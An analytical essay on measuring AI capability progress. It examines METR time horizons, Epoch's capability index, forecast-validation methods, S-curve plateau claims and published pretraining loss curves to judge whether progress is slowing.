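Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are too unreliable to support any conclusion. METR found most of its testers through its employees' contacts and used only about three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. The testers also lacked background knowledge. On problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. A "five-hour task" might therefore take someone who knows the code an hour.

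If the human times were all too long by the same factor, correcting them would shrink every horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. Witkin replies that the error may grow with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers did the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

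Models may also have seen some answers in training. Witkin identified 35 of the families of similar tasks in METR's main collection and found public solutions for 11. When METR removed the tasks it counts as public, which make up about 15% of its later suite, most models' time horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model is just very good at a few of them.

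The most important objection for judging a plateau is that the tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point of messiness cut the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, so within this range messiness affects how well models perform more than how fast they improve. Nobody knows whether that holds for work as messy as writing a research paper.

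Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph "cannot be saved". The times are poor evidence of how much of a professional's job a model could do, but much better evidence of whether newer models can do harder software tasks than older ones.

### Why "faster" depends on the scale

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that there is a more basic difficulty: AI has no scale on which each step is the same size, as degrees are on the Celsius scale. Without one, we can't say whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but isn't 50% better.

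The time horizon shows how the choice of scale can mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That gain of 426 minutes was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2's horizon of two seconds to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suspects that the doublings depend as much on people as on AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder, so a steady gain in AI ability would appear as exponential growth in the length of tasks it can do. Some doublings may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

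The ECI has a similar weakness. The spacing of its scale depends on assuming that every benchmark's scores follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in position and steepness. Lewis also found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of the newer ones test mathematics, code and reasoning. If these tests favour reasoning models, the index could have sped up in 2024 because the tests changed. METR's suite also combines different sets of tasks, very short ones and longer ones, so the two measures may agree because of how their tests were put together. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the steeper slopes may be real and the index may handle them correctly.

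The same benchmark scores can suggest either faster or slower progress, depending on how gains are measured. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1% on FrontierMath in June 2024, o1 scored 9% that December, and GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025. The second gain was larger in percentage points (18 versus 8) but smaller as a multiple (threefold versus ninefold).

| Scale | June to December 2024 | December 2024 to August 2025 |
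|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, points gained a month | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| FrontierMath, percentage growth a month | 45% | 15% |
| ECI, points gained a month | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Progress sped up by two-thirds on the first scale and slowed on the other two, though three models are too few to establish a trend on any of these scales. The FrontierMath scores can reasonably be read either in points, to see how many more problems a model can solve, or as percentage growth, to check whether progress is exponential.

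Lewis's argument weakens claims about a slowdown much more than claims about a plateau. Changing the scale can make a rising line bend, but if new models stop beating old ones, growth is zero whether it is measured in minutes, doublings or index points.

### What an index is still good for

The best defence of indices is that they predict results not used to build them. Ho and colleagues' method uses no information about release dates or how long tasks take people. They fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons for about 60% of the models that had both. For the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. When scores from individual benchmarks were used instead, the median was 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

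On that fit, each rise of 0.19 on their original scale doubles the time horizon. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on METR's graph. The second looks more dramatic because the two axes use different scales.

Lewis grants that straight lines fit the scores as well as the S-curve and would leave the broad picture much the same. The index's broad results therefore don't depend on one arbitrary formula, but the data also can't show which formula gives steps of equal size. An index of this kind is more like a consumer price index than a thermometer, because it is a convention for summarising many changes in one number. A lasting change in its growth is worth investigating as long as the basket of tests didn't change at the same time.

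A single overall score also hides differences between models. Claude models do better than their overall scores predict on a test of repairing software and worse on one that uses images, while several of Google's Gemini models do the reverse. A company that shifted its effort from code to images could appear to slow down on an index made up mostly of code and mathematics tests.

### Which measure for which question

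The measures differ in more than their scales:

| Measure | Range | Independence from developers | Resistance to training for the test | Work that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | Narrow, often one to three years of progress | Depends on who runs it | Low if the questions are public | Usually none |
| User preference ratings | No maximum, but flattens when users stop noticing gains | Fairly high, since users vote | Low, since developers can train models to please | Broad but shallow |
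| ECI | Wide, as long as new tests overlap with old ones | Mixed, since it includes some scores that developers report | Moderate, since a developer would have to target many tests | Little |
| Time horizon | Seconds to about a week | High, since METR runs the tests | Fairly high, since most tasks are private | Little |
| Blind grading by experts | Wide, as long as the experts can judge the work | High if outsiders run it | Fairly high if the tasks are new | The best available |

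The simplest way to find out whether progress has stopped altogether is to run the newest model and the previous best one on several hard, unsaturated tests under the same conditions. Only the order of the scores matters, so the comparison works even if equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in capability. Private tests are best, because a developer can't train on them.

Judging whether progress has slowed requires a measure with a long record that, unlike pretraining loss, reflects later training. In practice, the options are the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. Anyone claiming a slowdown should name the scale before looking at the results and check that the slowdown also appears on a fixed set of tests.

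A manager deciding what software work to hand over to a model should look at the 80% horizon, which was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon in the original study, and then try the model on the firm's own messy tasks. A company that wants to know whether its customers will notice an upgrade should use preference ratings. Lewis thinks economic figures such as revenue are the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because people care about them directly. That may be true for judging AI's effects, but not for detecting a stall, since revenue can rise without better models.

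Someone has to pay people to judge work that no program can mark. METR has begun to do this on a small scale. Newsroom America reported that, besides asking models to design tests, METR had them score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. To detect a plateau in such work, graders would have to judge successive models' output without knowing which model produced it, using the same tasks and standards from year to year.

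## Testing the trend for a slowdown

The newest scores on the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon may or may not still follow the earlier trend. One can test this by fitting each account of progress to some of the scores, using it to forecast the others, and comparing the errors. This is better than judging from a chart, because people easily see a bend in a few scattered points, especially if they expect one.

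### Setting the rules in advance

Anyone testing for a slowdown first needs a fixed rule for which models to include. One common rule is to include every model that beat all earlier ones when it came out. Another is to include every main numbered release from a few named companies. Without a fixed rule, a sceptic can include a small, cheap model that falls below the trend, while an enthusiast can leave it out.

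The rule should also fix the start date and the version of the data. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its time horizons. Gaps in the data can also mislead. METR warns that its list does not include all of the most capable models, and for a time in 2026 it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Next, the tester writes down the rival curves before looking at the recent scores. The list needs at least a steady trend, a break to a lower rate and a curve that levels off. It also needs a curve that speeds up, or the tester may mistake the end of a short burst for a slowdown. Curves with more adjustable numbers nearly always fit old data better, so a good fit to the past doesn't show which curve is right.

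The tester then fits each curve to the early data alone and uses it to forecast the later scores. The usual measure of error squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so one large miss counts more than several small ones. After that, the tester adds the next release to the early data, refits every curve and forecasts again. Statisticians call this expanding-window validation. Each forecast uses only the data that was available at that point.

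The last step is to repeat the comparison with each release left out in turn. If leaving one out changes which curve does better, the result depends on that single release.

A small calculation with Epoch AI's scores shows why this matters. Seven releases set a new ECI record between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and a straight line through their scores rises by 17.7 points a year. One forecast extends that line, and the other assumes growth at half that rate from the day of o3's release.

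| Next record-setting model | Actual score | Steady growth | Growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 148.8 | 149.0 | 147.7 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 151.8 | 149.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 150.3 | 154.8 | 150.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 154.0 | 156.8 | 151.6 |

(Each new set of results shifts all the scores on the index slightly, so these differ a little from some quoted earlier.)

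The first three models, all released within six months of o3, seem to be good evidence of a slowdown, but that evidence depends largely on GPT-5 Pro. Across all three, the halved forecast has a typical error of 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the steady forecast. Without GPT-5 Pro, the errors are nearly the same, at 1.0 and 1.3. The result for Gemini 3 Pro, released six weeks later, was almost midway between the two forecasts.

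The steady forecast was also too steep, because it was fitted to a year in which the arrival of reasoning models caused a one-off jump of several points in scores. It rose faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI later found for reasoning models alone, so even healthy progress would have fallen short of it.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI first looked for a date when growth in the index changed. It found one in April 2024, when the frontier's growth sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

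A search like this can easily find a change in trend that isn't real, because two lines joined at the best possible date will always fit at least as well as one. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore ran a stricter test of how well eight curves forecast four measures of capability. Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and the mock AIME, and the fourth from WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems.

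| Measure | Earliest forecasts used data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Faster than one straight line |
| Time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Faster than one straight line |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Faster than one straight line |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | One straight line forecast best |

The simplest of the eight curves was a straight line, *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time. Another fitted one line to reasoning models and a separate line to all other models. A third could bend at a single date, but only if the improvement in fit justified the extra parameters. The other five curved upwards: a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which reaches infinity at the date *t*₀.

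Epoch AI scored the forecasts over several periods of up to a year. It chose six months as the main one because a shorter period would hardly test a forecast and a longer one would leave too little data.

It also prepared the data in four ways. One version used record-setting models, another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two gave every day a score. If a developer splits one advance into three releases, the chart gains three points instead of one, which can look like faster progress. Filling in the days between records with a sloping line removes that effect.

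Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models' scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On any single measure, several of the upward curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

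To check whether a few releases decided the ranking, Epoch AI reran the comparison, leaving out one release or one continuous tenth of the daily data at a time. It also counted as a best performer any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this check approximate, and it doesn't give a confidence interval.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so recent gains may depend on the conditions models train under. The record from before reasoning models is also short, so a real change could have gone undetected.

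The three positive results aren't fully independent. The ECI includes many mathematics and programming tests, and the time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, so gains in those subjects would raise all three.

None of the study's eight curves levels off, and five can only bend upwards. A slowdown could have been the best fit only as a break to a lower rate or as a shallower line for reasoning models. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up in 2024 than that no slowdown was beginning in early 2026. A test for a slowdown could let the quadratic bend downwards and add an S-curve.

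The winning curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had been important, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to give them a separate trend line.

### The S-curve that turned in June 2025

In the best-known statistical case for a plateau, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve, which eventually levels off, to METR's data. The curve passed its inflection point on June 6, 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Since METR records time horizons in minutes, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

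Most of that advantage comes from measuring the errors in minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes when the true figure is two seconds, and gives GPT-5 a horizon of 120 minutes when the true figure is 137. The curve is off by a factor of 60 for GPT-2 and by only 12% for GPT-5. But in minutes the errors are about 2 and 17, so after squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 75 times as much as the GPT-2 error. If the errors are measured in logarithms and then squared, the GPT-2 error counts about 950 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

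METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms, so a comparison in minutes measures errors that the fit was not designed to minimise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

Logarithms suit these data better because least squares works best when the measurements are all about equally uncertain. According to METR (2026), the margin of error on a time horizon has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. That is a few minutes for a model with a five-minute horizon, but hours for GPT-5. On a logarithmic scale, the two margins are the same size.

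Using minutes gives the most weight to recent models, where a plateau would show up. A tester can get the same benefit by keeping the logarithms and checking whether the newest models fall below the trend.

The other weakness is that only three of the 15 models in the fit, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out after the supposed inflection point. An S-curve's ceiling can depend heavily on a single late measurement. In an invented example, three models released at equal intervals have horizons of 30, 70 and 140 minutes, and exactly one S-curve of this kind passes through all three.

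| Last measurement | Ceiling of the S-curve |
|---|---|
| 126 minutes (10% lower) | 3.5 hours |
| 140 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| 154 minutes (10% higher) | 15 hours |
| 168 minutes (20% higher) | None |

A 10% error in the last measurement moves the ceiling from under 6 hours to 15, and a 20% error removes it. METR's margin of error is far larger than 20%. Fifteen models constrain a curve better than three, but the early models add little information when the curve is fitted in units of minutes. METR gives this sensitivity as its reason for not using an S-curve, since tiny differences lead to wildly different ceilings when the data cover only the early part of the curve.

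Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to all 15 models, which left none for testing a forecast. They acknowledged this and asked for the curves to be judged against later data, which are now available.

### What later models did to the ceiling

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's time horizons for o3, released in April 2025, as 1 hour 32 minutes and for Grok 4, released in July, as 1 hour 50 minutes. The frontier in early June was therefore around 1 hour 40 minutes, so the S-curve's ceiling, at twice that height, is a little under three and a half hours. The table compares later results with it.

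| Model | METR published the result | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | About 12 |

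Claude Opus 4.5 passed the ceiling on the same set of tasks that Ge and colleagues had used. The margin of error for its result ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so the result alone was weak evidence. METR had published it about seven weeks before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared, but the paper's data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The later rows need adjusting because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) acknowledged that the new, larger suite estimates a slightly different quantity. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 2 hours 53 minutes on the old suite and 3 hours 57 minutes on the new one, an increase of 37%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it to about 4 hours 40 minutes, which is still below the low end of the margin for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours.

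Other corrections would change the comparison little. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, but that would raise both the ceiling and the later results. The growth also can't come from the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, because all these models are past it. Fithian found that outside that stretch, difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

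The pace of growth also contradicts the S-curve fit, because each doubling on an S-curve takes longer than the one before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

Capability did not level off at the ceiling predicted by the June 2025 curve. Someone could now fit a new S-curve with a later inflection point, and it would fit the new data equally well. But if supporters refit the curve after every miss, no data can prove it wrong. A new version deserves attention only if it specifies a ceiling and a date, and if its supporters abandon it when models pass that ceiling.

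The forecast from Ge and colleagues' two-part version, which treats the base model and reasoning separately, stayed close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. If the horizon doubles every seven months starting from GPT-5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both forecasts give roughly five to seven hours in July. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Progress was faster than either forecast, so the old seven-month trend failed too.

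Even a forecaster who expected fast growth underestimated it. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a frontier horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's result made the forecast look much too conservative, as Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November, the frontier had reached about a working week, at the top of Cotra's range. This was a fair test because Cotra had published the forecast and its range in advance.

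### METR's November 2026 update

The most recent check on the trend is the November update from Kinniment and colleagues, whose title reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's January estimates were about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025 and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. The new figure falls between them, so the update shows no clear sign of a lasting slowdown on this measure.

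A single horizon of "about a working week" would be weak evidence that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months rather than every seven. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, eight months of growth would give 56 hours at the faster rate and 26 hours at the slower one. The margin of error on the starting value runs from 5 to 66 hours, so a result near 40 hours fits either rate, though it does not fit a plateau that began in 2025. The evidence for the faster rate comes from the whole series of models, and it depends on METR's estimates of how long people would need for the new, very long tasks.

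METR can't yet test for a trend on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff's grades for AI-designed tests rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", but two verbal grades can't show whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Naam argues that progress on real work inside OpenAI was far slower between June and October than the benchmark trends implied. If that is right, METR's trend could continue while progress on messier work slowed, because the trend test covers only the kinds of tasks that went into it.

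### How long a slowdown would take to show

Even a good test needs time to detect a change, because scores scatter around any trend. In a hypothetical example, the ECI frontier has been rising by 15.5 points a year, and individual models score above or below that trend with a standard deviation (sigma) of 2 points. The tester reports a possible slowdown when a new model scores at least two sigmas, or 4 points, below the trend. If the trend had not changed, about one model in 44 would still score that low by chance.

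The expected wait in years is

wait = 2*s* / (*f* × *g*)

Here *s* is the scatter, *g* is the yearly growth before the change and *f* is the fraction of that growth that has disappeared. If progress stops completely, the gap reaches 4 points after 4 / 15.5 years, or about three months. If growth halves, it takes about six months.

| Change in growth | Gap opened each month | Wait if the old trend is known exactly | Wait if 12 releases define the old trend |
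|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.29 points | 3.1 months | 3.7 months |
| Halves | 0.65 points | 6.2 months | 8.1 months |
| Falls by a fifth | 0.26 points | 15.5 months | 32 months |

The last column assumes that the tester estimated the old trend from a dozen models released two months apart. Such a trend is uncertain by about one point a year, and the uncertainty grows as the tester extends the line into the future. This uncertainty adds less than a month to the time needed to detect a full stop, but it doubles the time needed to detect a mild slowdown. If a developer's progress slowed by a fifth, the change might go undetected for more than two and a half years, even if the developer did nothing to hide it.

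Real trends can be much less certain than that. Between December 2024 and October 2025, six models set ECI records, starting with o1 and ending with GPT-5 Pro. A line through their scores rises by 11 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.6 to 16.4. A tester therefore couldn't tell from those ten months of records whether progress was continuing at the 15 points a year seen since April 2024 or had returned to the earlier rate of 8.

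The waits in the table are also too short for a reliable alarm. When the expected gap is exactly 4 points, the next model is as likely to land above the alarm line as below it. For a 90% chance that the next model lands below the line, the expected gap has to reach about 6.6 points, assuming the old trend is known exactly. That takes five months if progress stops completely and ten if its pace halves.

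A more sensitive alarm would add to the false alarms, which are already common. With six releases a year and no real slowdown, the two-sigma rule has about a one in eight chance of going off at least once. Waiting for a second low score would prevent most of those false alarms, but the tester would have to wait for another release.

Developers release models irregularly, which makes the wait even longer. If the gap becomes large enough in month four but the next major model appears in month seven, the tester doesn't find out until then. Counting only record-setting models can make the wait worse, because in a full plateau no model sets a record and the tester gets no new scores. Counting main numbered releases is better, because it shows whether companies are still launching models that fail to beat the old best.

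A long gap between records on the ECI has already been misleading once. By Epoch AI's dates, no model beat o1 for 113 days, until Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on April 9, 2025, and o3 set another record a week later. Growth of 15.5 points a year would have added 4.8 points in those 113 days. Someone who measured the shortfall from o1's score would have declared a slowdown about three weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro set its record. That would have been a mistake because o1 was itself well above the trend.

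A slowdown now takes longer to detect in time horizons than in the index. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 implies a sigma of about 0.9 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a two-sigma gap from the trend would take nearly seven months to appear if progress stopped, and more than thirteen if its pace halved. METR notes that errors are somewhat smaller when comparing models with each other, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Adding longer tasks with measured human times would shorten the wait further.

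A gap that passes the test can still turn out to be a pause. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best score was 127.3. Growth of 8 points a year would have added almost 9 points, so the shortfall was about 7 points, well beyond the 4-point alarm line. GPT-4's score was very uncertain, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, but a tester using the two-sigma rule would have reported a slowdown in April 2024. Epoch AI later dated the start of the acceleration to that same month.

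## Checking the developers' internal records

A developer learns how strong a new model is months before its customers do. Its staff can measure the pretraining loss as soon as the first stage of training ends, and they can run capability tests before the safety checks. A stall should therefore appear first in the developer's internal records. Developers used to keep these records secret, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a loss curve, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records.

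Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves both include unreleased models. Anthropic's runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model from November. Unless these models disappoint outside the companies' own tests, the best public models should keep improving for at least the next few months.

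### Calculating the loss on four words

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I" and looks up the probability it assigns to "really", then gives it "I really" and looks up the probability of "like", and so on. The table uses invented probabilities for two models.

| Text so far | Next word | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln(*p*) | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln(*p*) |
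|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 5% | 3.00 | 10% | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 20% | 1.61 | 40% | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | | **2.30** | | **1.61** |

Model B gives each correct word twice the probability, which lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69. Reversing the logarithm gives the model's typical probability for the correct word: *e*^(−2.30) is 10% and *e*^(−1.61) is 20%. (It is a geometric average, so one very bad guess pulls it down a lot.)

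A real test does this for thousands of texts that the developer has held out of training, because a model could otherwise get a low loss by memorising them.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a good text predictor. On this view, a model's loss is the best single guide to where AI is going. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's software. The table combines rounded values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with those Anthropic quoted in its reply.

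| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 40–41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit, so the break doesn't depend on it.

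On the fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with 0.07 in the roughly three years before it. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

"Seven times" is a less stable figure than 0.156 because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the whole fall along the first fitted line. After GPT-4, the loss of OpenAI's main models hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Leaving out GPT-3.5 would bring the early rate even closer to zero and make the multiple much larger.

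The flat stretch in this curve was probably partly a choice, though someone who saw only the curve at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached a plateau. GPT-4.5 had already achieved a clearly lower loss in early 2025. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 had a similar loss in 2026. OpenAI therefore knew how to build a better predictor more than a year before its main models matched it. But GPT-4.5 was larger, and one explanation for slow pretraining is that a company may prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run and improve it with RL.

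### Whether the measurement caused the break

Toby Ord, the philosopher who argued that returns to RL were diminishing, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artifact. OpenAI measures loss on code, which developers have emphasized more in recent training. If a company replaced some of the novels in its training data with software, its next model's loss might fall from 0.90 to 0.80 on code but rise from 2.00 to 2.05 on ordinary prose. A chart for code alone would show rapid progress, even though the model had mostly improved at code at the expense of prose.

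Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested part of this objection on 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and which one Ivanov used barely changed how well loss predicted ECI scores. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than these developers did. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its own models' loss on prose.

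The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. If, hypothetically, it had 10,000 pieces of code and −ln(*p*) varied between them with a standard deviation of 2, chance would shift the average by about 0.02. That is about a year's change on the first line and an eighth of a year's on the second. Much of this error would cancel when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same code. The set's small size could therefore obscure slow progress before 2026, but would be unlikely to produce the later fall. An unrepresentative set would be a bigger problem, for example if newer training data happened to contain a lot of code in OpenAI's style.

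How a model splits text into pieces could also distort the chart. If a model splits a file into 1,000 pieces with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. If another model has the same total loss but splits the file into 900 longer pieces, its average is 1.00, so it looks worse even though it predicts the file equally well. OpenAI changed how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. An uncorrected change to longer pieces would have hidden some progress in the flat years, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

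### What flat loss implies about capability

When loss is flat, the raw model isn't getting better at predicting the test text. Later training can still raise capability, as it did with o3, which outscored GPT-4.5 despite a higher loss. The three Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet their AECI scores rose 10 points between June 2024 and February 2025. That is 15 points a year, about as fast as Anthropic's frontier was rising at the time.

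Ivanov's study estimates this for open models. Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores. Among models with equal loss, those released a year later score 6.9 points higher on average (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress would have continued without any improvement in loss. By the definitions used here, a halt in pretraining would therefore cause a slowdown rather than a plateau.

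However, the data cover only 18 months in which RL was growing quickly. If the gains from RL had also begun to shrink, 6.9 points would be too optimistic. Ivanov acknowledges that the result also may not apply to the largest closed models.

Loss can also be a poor guide because developers can change it without changing what a model can do. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns probability zero to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text is −ln(0), which is infinite, yet the model could be very capable. Less extreme changes have smaller effects. According to oaoage's summary, one of Kaplan's objections is that training design and test format can shift the loss.

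Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models better. Loss would then go flat because companies had decided to stop there. Kaplan shares the aim of keeping humans in control of AI that improves itself, but thinks basing a limit on loss has drawbacks, including that it would push developers towards RL, which could be more dangerous. Such a limit could also make the loss curve misleading, because capability could keep rising while loss stayed flat.

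Internal evidence for a plateau would be much stronger if loss and a capability index with room left for higher scores both stayed flat across several successive models at more than one company, while research budgets kept growing and no such limit was in force. At the end of 2026, the published curves show nothing like this.

### Why loss jumped and the indices did not

The opposite puzzle arose in February 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the ECI did not speed up to match. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on AECI. If every further drop of 0.028 brought another 10 points, a fall of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, whereas Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier is only 16.6. Two models are too few to establish how many points a given drop in loss brings, especially since GPT-4.5 may also have had better later training,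 but a gap this large still needs explaining.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note from December 5 in which METR offered a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model with a weaker base could keep up on an index if it gained more from long reasoning. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note has had less review than its usual reports.

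This could happen if one source of progress takes over from another. Suppose that an index rose by 15 points in 2025, with 2 from better base models and 13 from better use of long answers. In 2026, base models add 11 points and long answers add 4. The loss curve would bend sharply, but the index would rise by 15 points in both years. This resembles the relay of S-curves that Ge and colleagues described, except that pretraining has taken over again from reasoning.

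Researchers could test METR's explanation by giving old and new models the same problems at several fixed answer lengths. If it is right, the newest OpenAI models should be far ahead when the limit leaves little room for reasoning, and their lead should shrink as the limit rises. If Ord is right about code, they should have no unusual lead on short answers outside programming. Until someone runs that comparison, the loss curve is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has not reached a plateau, but weak evidence that its finished models are improving seven times as fast.

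### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

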